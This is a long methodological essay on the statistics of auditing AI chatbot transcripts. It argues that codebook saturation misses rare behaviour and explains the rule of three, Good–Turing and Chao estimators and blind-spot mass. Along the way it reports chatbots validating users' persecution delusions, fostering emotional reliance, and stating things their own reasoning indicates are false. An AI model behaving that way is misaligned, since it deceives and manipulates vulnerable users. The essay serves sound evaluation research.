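The criterion is lenient even as a test of precision. The confidence interval for an average keeps narrowing towards zero as the sample grows, roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size. If it is one unit wide with a single pairing, it is about 0.32 units wide with ten and 0.18 with 30, and it takes 400 pairings to reach 0.05, an actual reduction of 95%. The fitted curve presumably levels off much earlier because it covers only sizes up to 30. More data would still help after ten pairings, since going from ten to 30 would narrow the interval by more than 40%.

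The criterion works worst for events that never occurred. If all 30 results are zero, every artificial sample also consists of zeros, so the interval has no width and the measure counts as saturated after one pairing. But the Clopper–Pearson interval for no cases in one pairing runs from 0 to 97.5%, and even for no cases in 30 independent pairings it runs from 0 to 11.6%.

The suicide measure has the same problem with small counts. Four of Character.AI's 30 simulated patients died by suicide, compared with one of Gemini's 30. The Clopper–Pearson intervals, about 4% to 31% and 0.1% to 17%, overlap widely, and the study found no significant difference. This measure still counted as saturated, as did all the others.

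Counts can also be low because conversations ended early. Fewer self-harm crises occurred in conversations with the harmful chatbot than with the systems meant to help, probably because its patients left before they reached a crisis.

Thirty pairings were more useful for common events. Patients had 217 adverse outcomes with the ChatGPT version given minimal instructions and 362 with the version instructed in motivational interviewing, a clear difference in an unexpected direction. Steenstra and colleagues claim no more than this kind of comparison can support, and they say that saturation doesn't show a system to be "categorically safe" or free of "long-tail" risks.

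The study's most interesting discovery about the chatbots' behaviour came from reading the transcripts in which a patient had suffered a severe psychological breakdown. In these, the chatbot often dwelt on the patient's problems instead of helping with them. When one patient described depression as a flooded mine, the Character.AI psychologist argued about how to move through the tunnels until the patient said there was no "me" left. This pattern would be a useful addition to a codebook, but the figure of 9.68 doesn't indicate how many more such patterns the transcripts contain.

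### How finely the codebook divides behaviour

Suppose a reader does count new codes. The result then depends heavily on how finely she divides the assistant's behaviour.

The invented assistant takes the user's side in 5% of social conversations. With a single code for this, she waits 20 conversations on average for the first case. Now suppose she distinguishes five ways of doing it: calling the other person selfish, guessing at a personality disorder, advising the user to cut contact, drafting a hostile message and praising the user's restraint. If these are equally common and each case belongs to just one, every code has a prevalence of 1%, and the average wait until all five have appeared is

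100 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) ≈ 228 conversations.

The assistant hasn't changed, but saturation takes more than ten times as long. If some of the five were rarer than others, it would take even longer.

In a much larger example, *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic catalogued the values that Claude expresses. They define a value as a consideration, such as "transparency" or "healthy boundaries", that appears to guide a reply. They randomly sampled 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the reply depended on more than facts. A language model then named the values in each conversation and could coin new labels.

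The result was 3,307 different values. Five of them dominate, including "helpfulness", which occurs in 23.4% of the 308,210 retained conversations, and "professionalism", which occurs in 22.9%. Three quarters of the values each occur in less than 0.04% of the conversations, or fewer than about 123.

On these figures, a hundred conversations would reveal at most about 9% of such a list. Each conversation shows four values on average, so a hundred would contain about 400 mentions. About 124 of these would be mentions of the ten most common values, so the hundred conversations could show at most about 290 different values.

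Huang and colleagues also grouped the values into 266 clusters, then 26, then five broad categories: practical, epistemic, social, protective and personal. The same hundred conversations would very probably contain all five, since even a category with 5% of the mentions would come up about 20 times. A reader could therefore report saturation or an almost empty inventory from the same transcripts, depending on the level of grouping she used.

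The finest level can be too fine, because some of its entries differ mainly in wording. In the parallel list of values that users expressed, for example, "clarity" and "clear communication" are separate. Counting near-synonyms separately makes a list keep growing after new entries stop adding information. But five categories are too few for someone interested in social conversations, who would miss that "healthy boundaries" is disproportionately common when people ask for relationship advice.

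The list of 3,307 values is not complete either. To protect privacy, Huang and colleagues removed values that occurred in only one or a few conversations, so the rarest ones are missing. In a larger sample, some of them would have occurred often enough to be kept.

### Plateaus that don't last

In *Big Meaning*, Flanders, Nungsari and Cheong (2025) tested saturation directly on a collection of 2,530 news articles rather than on conversations. Three people coded attitudes to refugees in 52 of the articles. A language model had selected 34 of these because it predicted they would contain many different codes, and the other 18 were a random sample.

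Reading order affects the curve of new codes, because one rich article can produce a jump wherever it appears. Flanders and colleagues therefore recalculated the curve for 2,000 random orders and averaged the results. They drew each article only once per order, which avoids the duplicates that may have made the artificial interview studies stop too soon.

The curve for detailed codes hardly flattened, and the researchers thought it unlikely that even two or three times as many articles would exhaust them. The curve for themes, which combine many codes, did level off, although the same people had made both lists from the same articles. Nearly all the themes had appeared within 30,000 characters of the selected articles, while the random articles hadn't reached that level after more than 70,000.

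Many researchers consider only common codes to avoid endless detail. Flanders and colleagues applied a widely used stopping rule, "10 + 3", to codes that occurred at least three times. The rule requires at least 13 documents and a run of three with no new codes. The random articles met it after yielding nine common codes, and the selected articles met it after yielding 22. A researcher who had read only the random articles would have thought she had found all the common codes, although the same collection held many more.

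Part of this plateau is an artefact of counting. If a code must occur in three documents to qualify as common, its first appearance can't be in either of the last two. The end of the curve must therefore be flat, whatever the documents contain. Analysts also can't use this method during a study, because they don't yet know which codes will be common. For example, they could only establish afterwards that 35 of the 36 most-used codes had appeared by the twelfth interview in Ghana. When Flanders and colleagues instead counted a code at its third occurrence, the curve no longer levelled off. The articles still met the rule at times, but many new codes followed each apparent plateau.

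Tired readers can produce a plateau too. Flanders and colleagues suspect fatigue because their coders found fewer codes per article towards the end, even though the articles were in random order. Someone who reads a hundred conversations about loneliness in a week may well stop noticing things. A second reader who reads them in reverse order would help to show whether the later conversations contained little new or the first reader had missed it.

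The selected articles contained about twice as many different codes per 1,000 characters as the random ones. This suggests that a model could help build an inventory by choosing varied conversations for a person to read, although an earlier version of the selection method did no better than chance.

### Language models as coders

Having a language model read the transcripts eliminates reader fatigue and makes it possible to code thousands of conversations, but it also makes saturation harder to interpret.

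*Human vs. LLM-Based Thematic Analysis for Digital Mental Health Research* (Parkington, Teferra and colleagues, 2025) compared human and LLM coding of 99 interviews with healthcare workers who had tried a stressful virtual-reality simulation. A qualitative researcher developed one codebook. GPT-4o developed others, once without special preparation and once with access to a guide to thematic analysis. It reviewed each transcript individually, then combined the codes from the transcripts in batches of five.

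| | Human researchers | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts needed for saturation | 20–30 for frequent codes, all 99 for dispersed ones | 15–20 | 10–15 |
| Broad codes | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| Detailed codes | 65 | 22 | 22 |
| Relevant excerpts found in 20 transcripts | 428 | 417 | 251 |
| Themes | 9 | 6 | 6 |

The model in Parkington and colleagues' study seems to have reached saturation early mainly because it coded coarsely, though they count the early saturation as a gain in efficiency. The human researcher was still finding new distinctions in transcripts where the model found nothing to add. For instance, the researcher had eleven detailed codes for how realistic the simulation felt, and the model had eight. A third of the human themes were missing from both versions of the model's analysis.

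The excerpts are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Both versions of the model missed the same 44% of the passages that people had marked as relevant. Missing a passage doesn't necessarily mean missing a code, because the passage may repeat something the codebook already covers. The human codebook is also an imperfect standard. Another researcher might have made 40 codes or 90, and the model had a code for ethical considerations that the human list for the same questions lacked.

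An older experiment had the opposite result. In *Reflections on Inductive Thematic Saturation as a potential metric*, De Paoli and Mathis (2024) had GPT-3.5 code two sets of interviews, one of 10 and one of 39. They asked the model for the 15 most relevant themes in each interview. After each interview, it compared its new codes with the existing list and discarded duplicates. As Flanders and colleagues point out, new codes never stopped appearing, so De Paoli and Mathis proposed measuring how fast the number of unique codes grew relative to the total number of codes.

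With a quota of 15, a model will tend to produce 15 codes even for an interview that adds nothing, and it can't add a sixteenth for an unusually rich one. Whether the list grows then depends largely on how readily the model treats two labels as duplicates. For the same interviews, the curve would flatten if the model were told to merge labels strictly and keep rising if the instruction were loose.

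Researchers also disagree about whether poor results come from the model or from how people use it. De Paoli (2025), in *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?*, discusses a test by Jowsey and colleagues in which Microsoft's Copilot analysed interviews with parents and practitioners. Copilot found eight themes, all about the parents, while the original researchers had ten themes and 18 subthemes covering both groups. De Paoli blames the test's design, because Jowsey and colleagues supplied all the interviews at once and asked for every stage of the analysis in a single prompt.

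He is probably right that smaller steps would have helped, and today's models are also much more capable than the ones in these experiments, which date from 2024 or earlier. But if the prompt makes that much difference to what a model finds, it also affects when the model stops finding new codes. A report that a grader reached saturation after 15 conversations therefore means little unless it includes the prompt and the rule for merging codes.

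A model coding transcripts may stop adding codes because its list is complete or because it has stopped distinguishing new behaviour from old. To check which, a person can read twenty or thirty conversations from after the model's saturation point and write down any behaviour that no code describes. If she finds several new types, the model's codes were too coarse or it missed behaviour. If she finds none, the codebook probably covers what the assistant commonly does, but thirty conversations are too few to test whether it covers rare behaviour.

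## Why rare behaviour escapes a saturated sample

Suppose a reader has been through 100 social conversations with an assistant, and the last 20 added nothing to her codebook. She concludes that it now covers every kind of behaviour that matters. This follows if three premises are true:

- The conversations she read represent the target population.
- Any behaviour that matters is common enough to have appeared in them.
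- She would have recognised it when it appeared.

Random sampling makes the sample representative of one log over one period, but the log itself may be incomplete. If users delete half of the conversations in which the assistant gave bad advice, bad advice will look about half as common as it is. DePaulo, a market-research consultant, suggests planning the sample as though hard-to-recruit customers were half as numerous as they are. The same adjustment would work for deleted conversations.

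A reader can miss a rare behaviour even when it appears in the sample. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects before drawing conclusions from a trial that reported none. If a reader of transcripts notices only half the cases of a behaviour, it is effectively half as common in her sample. She may also dismiss cases she does notice. Van Rijnsoever (2017), in *(I Can’t Get No) Saturation*, advises researchers to examine a code critically if it has turned up only once, because the source may have given false information, though he adds that the code may simply be rare. False information is hardly a concern with transcripts, so if the assistant told one user to stop seeing a friend, this belongs on the inventory even if it happened in no other conversation.

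Better sampling and closer reading make both of these premises more accurate, but they can't fix the premise about frequency, which is false for rare behaviour.

### The chance of missing a behaviour

A random conversation lacks a behaviour of prevalence *p* with probability 1 − *p*. Two independent conversations both lack it with probability (1 − *p*)², and *n* conversations all lack it with probability

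(1 − *p*)ⁿ

Some contexts provoke the behaviour far more than others, but this doesn't affect the formula, because *p* is already an average over the contexts that users bring. Setting the expression equal to 5% and solving for *n* gives the number of conversations needed for a 95% chance of at least one case:

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

For the four rarer types in the invented example, the results are as follows.

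| Behaviour type | Prevalence | Chance that 100 conversations miss it | Conversations for a 95% chance of one case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the user's side without hearing the other party | 5% | 0.6% | 59 |
| Claims a personal experience | 1% | 37% | 299 |
| Discourages contact with a friend | 0.1% | 90% | 2,995 |
| Endorses a false accusation | 0.01% | 99% | 29,956 |

Something that happens once in 100 conversations has about a 37% chance of being missed by a sample of 100, though many people would expect it to turn up. The chance is about the same for any sample size at which one case would be expected on average, unless the sample is very small. DePaulo describes a clinic that could afford to interview only ten patients, all of whom were satisfied. If a moody member of staff had been upsetting one patient in ten, the chance of interviewing none of those patients would have been 35%.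 He reports that even quantitative researchers find this surprisingly high.

The calculation assumes independent conversations. Suppose the 100 conversations come from ten users with ten conversations each, and the assistant claims personal experiences in every conversation with 1% of users and never with anyone else. The sample then misses the behaviour whenever it includes none of those users, which happens 90% of the time, compared with 37% if the conversations were independent.

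Sim, Saunders and colleagues, in *Can sample size in qualitative research be determined a priori?*, object to any use of such formulas in qualitative research. They argue that the formulas treat instances of a theme as interchangeable, although a researcher will learn more from some than from others. This is a good objection if the goal is to understand why an assistant discourages contact with friends. No formula can predict how many cases a reader will need for that, but she can't learn from a case that isn't in her sample.

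Completing an inventory means finding many types, not just one. Van Rijnsoever simulated this with artificial populations of 5,000 sources and up to 101 codes. When there were 101 codes that appeared on average in fewer than a tenth of the sources, random sampling generally needed more than 1,000 sources for a 95% chance of finding every code. About 46 were enough if the researcher picked only sources that each added at least one new code.

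The figure of 46 understates the effort purposive sampling would take with transcripts, because the simulation didn't count sources rejected for adding nothing new. An interviewer can sometimes learn from a short phone call that a person has nothing to add, but a person or a model usually has to read a transcript to find that out.

### The rule of three

The same formula shows which rates a sample without a single case makes implausible. The chance of an empty sample falls to 5% when *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so this happens at

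*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a behaviour never appears in *n* conversations, 3/*n* is an upper 95% confidence bound on its rate, because a behaviour with any higher rate would be absent from a sample of that size less than 5% of the time. Medical researchers call this the rule of three, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30. For 30 conversations, the bound is 10%. The Clopper–Pearson limit is slightly higher, at 11.6%, because it allows only a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end.

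Someone who finds no endorsement of a false accusation in 100 conversations can therefore say that the rate is probably below 3%. The invented assistant's true rate is 0.01%, so using the bound as an estimate would overstate the rate by a factor of 300. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods, similarly describes how regulatory guidance uses 3/*n* to assign a frequency to some side effects that nobody observed in the trials, which can make them appear more common than they are.

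The bound also applies only to a behaviour that the reader has named. Saying that no unseen type of behaviour occurs in more than 3% of conversations is a stronger claim. If the assistant had twenty types of behaviour, each occurring in exactly 3% of conversations, a sample of 100 would have about a 5% chance of missing any given type, and would miss about one of the twenty on average.

### Stopping too soon

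The run without new codes that a saturation rule relies on is usually much shorter than the whole sample. Suppose the reader has found the three common types in the example, which are reassurance, clarifying questions and taking the user's side. The next conversation shows none of the other three with probability

0.99 × 0.999 × 0.9999 ≈ 0.989

When half of the behaviours on the list are still missing, the probability that 20 conversations in a row show none of them is about 80%, so the reader would usually stop at this point without finding them. The table gives this probability for other run lengths and for codebooks at different stages.

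| Length of run | Types at 5% and below still unseen | Types at 1% and below still unseen | Types at 0.1% and below still unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 conversations | 83% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 20 conversations | 29% | 80% | 98% |
| 50 conversations | 4% | 57% | 95% |
| 100 conversations | 0.2% | 33% | 90% |

The run of three in the "10 + 3" rule is almost worthless here. The assistant takes a user's side in one conversation in twenty, so a reader who had not yet seen it do so would still find no example in a run of three 83% of the time. A run of 50 is a reasonable test for behaviour that common.

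Empty runs also become more likely as the codebook grows, because the reader tends to find the common types first, leaving only rare ones. A run therefore tests how often the unseen types occur in total. It can't distinguish one unseen type from thirty even rarer ones, or show how harmful they are.

A run of conversations with nothing new is still some evidence that the codebook is complete. Suppose the reader began by thinking it equally likely that her codebook was complete or that it lacked exactly the three rarer types. After 20 conversations with nothing new, the probability that it lacks them falls from 50% to 44%.

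Short conversations can make the problem worse. In *Open-ended interview questions and saturation*, Weller, Vickers and colleagues (2018) analysed 28 sets of interviews in which people listed everything they could think of on a topic, such as fruits or things that mothers do. They defined saturation as the point where the next person would add no more than one new item. Reaching it took a median of 75 people, with a range of 15 to 194. To their surprise, saturation came sooner when each person listed fewer items, probably because someone who names three items has fewer chances to name a new one. Similarly, a sample of one-message conversations with an assistant could stop showing new behaviours early, even though the assistant may do much more in longer ones.

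### How rare the serious cases are

The invented prevalences of 0.1% and 0.01% are realistic. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They were looking for conversations that could undermine a user's own judgment in one of three ways:

- **Reality distortion** could leave the user with false beliefs, for instance when Claude confirms a delusion about a government plot.
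- **Value judgment distortion** involves the user handing moral judgments over to Claude, such as whether a partner is a bad person.
- **Action distortion** involves the user handing over decisions or actions that depend on personal values, such as what to write to an ex-partner.

A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first screened out conversations that had hardly any relevance, such as purely technical ones, or in which the user had malicious intent. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each form. On a set that people had also labelled, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of the human rating. Some moderate cases could still have been rated severe, or the reverse, and these errors could noticeably change the severe rates because moderate cases are so much more common.

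The rates in the table come from Anthropic's summary of the study. The last two columns apply the formulas above to the severe cases.

| Form | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Chance that 100 conversations contain no severe case | Conversations for a 95% chance of one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 93% | 3,900 |
| Value judgment distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | 95% | 6,300 |
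| Action distortion | 1 in 50 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 98% | 18,000 |

Someone who read 100 random conversations would probably see a mild case of each form but no severe ones. Her codebook might then include "agrees too readily" and seem to cover the behaviour. But agreeing that a colleague was rude is very different from confirming that the colleague belongs to a conspiracy. The mild cases could at least prompt her to search for worse ones.

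These rates cover all of Claude's consumer traffic. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for at least one form in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% in software development. Someone reading relationship and lifestyle conversations would therefore see moderate cases fairly soon. Severe cases are presumably more common there too, though they don't report a separate figure. If severe reality distortion were ten times as common in these conversations as overall, or about 1 in 130, a sample of 100 would still miss it 46% of the time.

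The severe cases may also be easy to miss within a transcript. In one group of conversations, Claude validated users' claims of persecution over 30 to 50 exchanges or more, as the claims grew steadily more elaborate. A reader who skims the first few replies might think Claude was only being sympathetic.

The recognition premise can fail even in an enormous sample. Sharma and colleagues looked for signs that users had actually adopted value judgments that weren't their own, and found none in the 1.5 million conversations. Taken literally, the rule of three would put the rate below 1 in 500,000. But the method could detect this only if users expressed regret in the same conversation, and the researchers warn against treating the result as evidence of absence. They were right to, because conversations with such signs apparently do occur. Anthropic reports how users rated them in a separate collection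 of user feedback.

OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT are also low, but they count replies instead of conversations. Williams and colleagues measured 20 categories of misbehaviour. The most common was presenting facts that the model's own reasoning indicates are untrue, which occurred in 322.3 of every 100,000 replies, or about one in 310. On average, 100 random replies would contain examples of 1.3 of the 20 categories, and there is at least a 23% chance that they would contain none.

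Replies that foster harmful emotional reliance made up 32.1 of every 100,000. A sample needs about 9,300 independently drawn replies to have a 95% chance of including at least one. Replies that reinforce delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs made up 5.2 of every 100,000, so the sample would need about 58,000.

If each conversation has ten replies, a 95% chance of seeing a case of emotional reliance could require between about 930 and 9,300 conversations, depending on how much the cases cluster within conversations. The rate per reply therefore can't be compared directly with Claude's rate of 1 in 1,300 conversations, and the two studies also measured different things.

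A small sample can also miss a large increase in a rare behaviour. The emotional-reliance rate rose by a factor of about 2.5 between GPT-5.2, where it was 12.6 per 100,000, and GPT-5.4. A reader of 100 random replies from each model would have had about a 1% chance of seeing a case from GPT-5.2 and about a 3% chance of seeing one from GPT-5.4.

A larger sample has the same problem with rarer behaviour. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of missing it is 90%, the same as the chance that a sample of 100 conversations misses a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000.

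### Whether a description may leave out exceptions

Defenders of saturation can fairly say that the method was never meant to find rare events. Glaser and Strauss wanted to know when further data would stop developing a category, which concerns recurring patterns. Weller and colleagues propose that researchers stop once they have the most salient items, meaning those that many people mention or that people mention early, instead of trying to collect everything. Small samples can do well by this standard. Ten people who listed as much as they could produced 95% of the most salient ideas, but ten people limited to three answers each produced only 53%.

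On this view, a reader who stops with the three common types can describe the assistant's typical behaviour well without reading 30,000 conversations. She can write that the assistant often reassures people, sometimes asks a question and occasionally takes the user's side, and add that she could easily have missed anything that occurs in fewer than 3% of conversations. Without that caveat, people may mistake her description for a complete list.

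The defence makes saturation depend on counting. DePaulo considers clients who want only the typical or majority view and so don't worry about missing minority opinions. He replies that their study has become quantitative, because saying what most customers think means estimating that more than 50% of them think it. Similarly, a reader who calls a behaviour typical because it kept recurring is making a claim about its prevalence, so she should count the cases and give an interval, which saturation doesn't provide.

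How much it matters to miss rare behaviour depends partly on how many people use the assistant. An interviewer who misses a view held by one person in 1,300 has probably lost little. But Sharma and colleagues calculate that the same rate in a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would mean about 76,000 conversations a day with severe potential for reality distortion. The calculation assumes that Claude's rate would hold for another chatbot, which nobody has shown, but even a tenth of that rate would mean about 7,600 such conversations a day.

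How much a behaviour matters also depends on its severity. In the invented example, the assistant takes the user's side fifty times as often as it discourages contact with a friend. If discouraging contact does more than fifty times as much harm on average, the rarer behaviour causes more harm in total. Weller and colleagues can treat prevalence as a sign of importance because they want to know which ideas matter in a culture. In an assistant's replies, a rare behaviour can easily matter more than a common one.

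A company also cannot count on complaints to reveal what a small sample missed. In Claude's feedback data, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. People with false beliefs may like having them confirmed. Anthropic found that ratings stayed favourable even when users seemed to have acted on false beliefs.

The strongest reason to look beyond common behaviour is that exceptions may fall repeatedly on the same people. In the earlier example, people with no other confidant account for 0.2% of social conversations, and the assistant discourages contact with a friend in half of those. A random sample of 100 has an 82% chance of including nobody from this group, and a sample of 1,000 would include only about two of their conversations. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the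 rule of three applies within subgroups, but *n* must then be the size of the subgroup. The approximation is invalid for two conversations, where the exact upper bound is 78%. A reader who found no case in those two could therefore say almost nothing about how the assistant treats isolated people, even after reading 1,000 conversations.

If she could identify the group and draw from it directly, five independent conversations would give her a 97% chance of seeing the behaviour.

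## Estimating what the sample has not shown

A reader who reports saturation gives no figure for what she may have missed. Statisticians can often estimate this from the types she has already found, mainly by counting how many appeared only once or twice.

### The unseen-species problem

Alexander Corbet, a British naturalist, trapped butterflies in Malaya for two years in the early 1940s. Back in England, he asked the statistician Ronald Fisher how many new species he could expect to find on a second trip. As Eriksson (2026) explains in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, the question changes with the length of that trip:

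- If Corbet catches just one more butterfly, he wants to know how likely it is to belong to a new species. Statisticians call this probability the missing mass.
- If the second trip has a fixed length, he wants to know how many new species he will catch on it.
- If the trip never ends, he wants to know how many species he has yet to catch altogether.

A sample of transcripts can miss many types of behaviour even when the next conversation is unlikely to reveal a new one. If an assistant has a thousand undiscovered types of behaviour, each occurring once in a million conversations, a new one will appear only about once in 1,000 conversations.

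### Types seen once

Suppose a reader has coded 200 social conversations and found 14 types of behaviour. Six types appeared in one conversation each, three in two each, and two in three each. The three common types appeared in 10, 30 and 80 conversations.

To estimate what the next conversation will add, she can take one conversation out of the sample and check whether it would have added anything to a codebook made from the other 199. It would have done so only if it contains a type that appears nowhere else. If she repeats this for every conversation in turn, the 200 conversations add six types between them, or 6/200 = 0.03 each. She can expect about the same from the next one. Writing *f*₁ for the number of types seen exactly once (the singletons) and *n* for the number of conversations, the estimate is

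*f*₁/*n*

The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, uses the types that appear exactly once in a sample of *n* conversations to estimate the combined prevalence of the types that haven't appeared. A type with prevalence *p* is absent from the sample and present in the next conversation with probability *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ. It appears exactly once in the sample with probability *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing the second probability by *n* gives almost exactly the first when *p* is small, so the number of types seen once, divided by *n*, approximates the combined prevalence of the unseen types, whatever their individual prevalences are.

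Good assumed that every observation belongs to one species, which makes *f*₁/*n* a probability, but a conversation can show several types of behaviour. *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models* (Ayed, Battiston and colleagues, 2019) shows that *f*₁/*n* then estimates the expected number of new types in the next conversation, which can be greater than 1. If four long interviews contain 20 codes that each occur in only one interview, the fifth should add about five. For the 200 conversations, 0.03 new types per conversation means that the next one has at most about a 3% chance of showing anything new, and a lower chance if unseen types tend to occur together.

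An estimate based on six singletons is rough. If the types occur independently of one another, its standard error is approximately √(*f*₁ + 2*f*₂)/*n*, where *f*₂ is the number of types seen exactly twice. Here that is √12/200, or 0.017, so the true figure could plausibly be 0.01 or 0.06. The estimate is still more informative than a run of conversations without new codes, because at a true rate of 0.03, 20 conversations in a row have about a 54% chance of producing no new code.

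The estimate depends on the singletons, so a reader who tidies the codebook by deleting types that appeared only once will estimate that nothing is missing. For example, nobody can apply the formula to Huang and colleagues' published list of Claude's values, because it leaves out the rarest ones. A reader whose grader coins its own labels can just as easily overestimate what is missing. If three of the reader's six singletons are only rewordings of common types, the correct estimate is 0.015.

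Several conversations from the same user may not be independent. Eriksson observes that butterflies of one species cluster together, so independence is a more plausible assumption for days of trapping than for individual butterflies. The equivalent here is to count users instead of conversations. Suppose the 200 conversations come from 40 people, and eight types each appear with only one person, perhaps in several conversations. The estimate is then 8/40, or 0.2 new types from the next person.

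### How many types are missing

A missing mass of 0.03 could come from six unseen types with a prevalence of 0.5% each or from 3,000 with a prevalence of 0.001% each. Anne Chao derived a lower bound on the number in 1984:

number of unseen types ≥ *f*₁²/(2*f*₂)

For the 200 conversations, this gives 36/6, so at least about six types are missing. An exact version multiplies the result by (*n* − 1)/*n*, which makes almost no difference here.

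The bound relates three expected counts, each a sum over all types. The expected number of unseen types is Σ(1 − *p*)ⁿ, the expected number of singletons is Σ*np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹, and the expected number of types seen twice is close to Σ½*n*²*p*²(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of the second sum can't exceed twice the product of the other two, and rearranging gives the bound.

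The bound is exact when all types are equally common. If about 16 types each have a prevalence of 0.5%, a sample of 200 conversations would on average miss six, show six once and three twice. If prevalences vary, the bound underestimates the number missing, because a very rare type adds one to that number but hardly anything to the expected numbers seen once or twice.

The formula uses observed counts in place of expected ones, so an unlucky sample can also put the lower bound above the true value. If one of the three types seen twice had appeared a third time, *f*₂ would be two and the bound would be nine. If no type has appeared exactly twice, the formula divides by zero, and statisticians usually use *f*₁(*f*₁ − 1)/2 instead.

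In *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026) asked a language model fifteen times which oil producer is a close ally of the United States. The replies named six countries, three of them once, two of them twice and one eight times. Good–Turing estimates the missing mass at 3/15, or 0.2, and Chao's formula gives a lower bound of 9/4, or 2.25, on the number of unseen answers. For the test, the researchers assumed that there were 21 unseen answers, each with a probability of 1%. Good–Turing came very close to the assumed missing mass of 0.21, while Chao's bound was correct but far below 21.

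They also propose a correction for small samples, where one extra occurrence can change the estimate a lot. The correction moves the estimate towards 0.5 when singletons make up much of what was found in the sample. In this example, it raises the estimate only from 0.2 to 0.204. A researcher with 15 observations probably needs a wide interval more than a small adjustment.

### Predicting a larger sample

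The reader might want to know what another 100 conversations would add before paying somebody to code them. Good and Toulmin published a formula for this in 1956. If the new sample is *t* times as large as the old one, the expected number of new types is

*f*₁*t* − *f*₂*t*² + *f*₃*t*³ − …

For another 100 conversations, *t* is ½, and the formula gives 6/2 − 3/4 + 2/8, or 2.5 new types. This is a little below the 3 she would get by multiplying 0.03 by 100, because the chance of finding a new type falls as more types are found. The three common types contribute almost nothing, since ½ raised to the tenth power is already about 0.001.

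At *t* = 1, the terms for the common types are no longer negligible. Each common type adds 1 to the prediction if it appeared in an odd number of conversations and subtracts 1 if the number was even. The three common types, with counts of 10, 30 and 80, each subtract 1, so the prediction for another 200 conversations is 6 − 3 + 2 − 3 = 2. If the assistant had shown the most common behaviour in 81 conversations instead of 80, the prediction would be 4. At *t* = 2, the type with a count of 80 subtracts 2⁸⁰, or about 10²⁴. The formula is therefore useless much beyond a doubling of the sample, and for a codebook this small it is already unreliable at a doubling.

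Later methods give less weight to the terms for common types. In *Estimating the number of unseen species* (2015), Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu constructed estimators that work for values of *t* up to a multiple of log *n*, and proved that no method can do better without further assumptions. For a sample of 200 conversations, log *n* is about 5, and predicting what 1,000 more would show also means setting *t* to 5. But their result describes what happens as samples grow, so it doesn't guarantee a good prediction at this sample size.

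Accuracy worsens quickly well before that limit. According to *Dualizing Le Cam's method for functional estimation* (2019), the smallest achievable squared error, divided by the square of the number of new observations, shrinks roughly in proportion to *n*^(−2/(*t* + 1)). Ignoring logarithmic factors, halving the typical error takes four times as much data at *t* = 1, 16 times at *t* = 3 and about 1,000 times at *t* = 9.

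Predicting further ahead requires an assumption about the shape of the tail. Eriksson considers the case where the number of types grows as a power of the sample size, and estimates that power from the share of types seen once. For the 200 conversations, the share is 6/14, or 0.43. A sample ten times as large would then contain about 2.7 times as many types (10^0.43), or about 24 new ones. But if the assistant has only six more types of behaviour, each with a prevalence of 0.5%, the larger sample will reveal only those six. A codebook of 14 types is too small to show which assumption is closer to the truth.

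### Types too rare to leave singletons

Suppose the assistant also has 20 harmful types of behaviour, each occurring once in 100,000 conversations. A sample of 200 conversations would contain 0.04 cases on average and would have a 96% chance of containing none. The reader's counts would almost certainly be the same as before, so her estimates would still be 0.03 and at least six.

Neither estimate would be wrong. The 20 harmful types raise the expected number of new types in the next conversation by only 0.0002, and "at least six" is still true when 26 are missing, although it isn't much use to someone worried about the other 20.

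If these 20 types were the only ones left to find, the reader would probably have no singletons and would estimate the missing mass as zero, when the true value would be one in 5,000. This error is small in absolute terms, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would produce 20,000 of these conversations daily. Mossel and Ohannessian (2015) proved in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* that, without assumptions about the distribution, no method can guarantee an estimate of the missing mass that is accurate relative to its size.

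Missing mass also does not measure severity. A new way of wishing the user luck counts as much as a new way of endorsing a false accusation, if they are equally common. An assistant with a missing mass of 3% consisting of pleasantries is safer than one with a missing mass of 0.02% consisting of the 20 harmful types, so ranking the two by missing mass would put them in the wrong order.

### Blind-spot mass

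Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, apply these ideas to the situations a deployed machine-learning system encounters. They divide its possible inputs into states and define blind-spot mass as the total probability of the states that occur fewer than *τ* times in a sample. With *τ* = 1, this is the missing mass. With larger values, it also includes states that have too few examples to judge how well the system handles them. For social conversations, a state might combine who the user has quarrelled with, how upset the user is and who seems to be at fault.

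The Good–Turing approach extends to this case, with the estimate

(*f*₁ + 2*f*₂ + … + *τf*_τ)/*n*

With *τ* = 3, the estimate for the behaviour types in the 200 conversations is (6 + 6 + 6)/200, so the next conversation should contain on average 0.09 types that the reader has seen at most twice.

Pal and colleagues tested their measure on hospital records and on data from wearable sensors used to recognise activities such as walking. In the hospital data, each state was a group of related diagnoses. With *τ* = 5, the blind-spot mass was about 95%, so about 261 of the 275 admissions fell into groups with fewer than five admissions. The blind-spot mass was also about 95% in the sensor data, and Pal and colleagues take the match as evidence that poor coverage is a general property of deployed systems.

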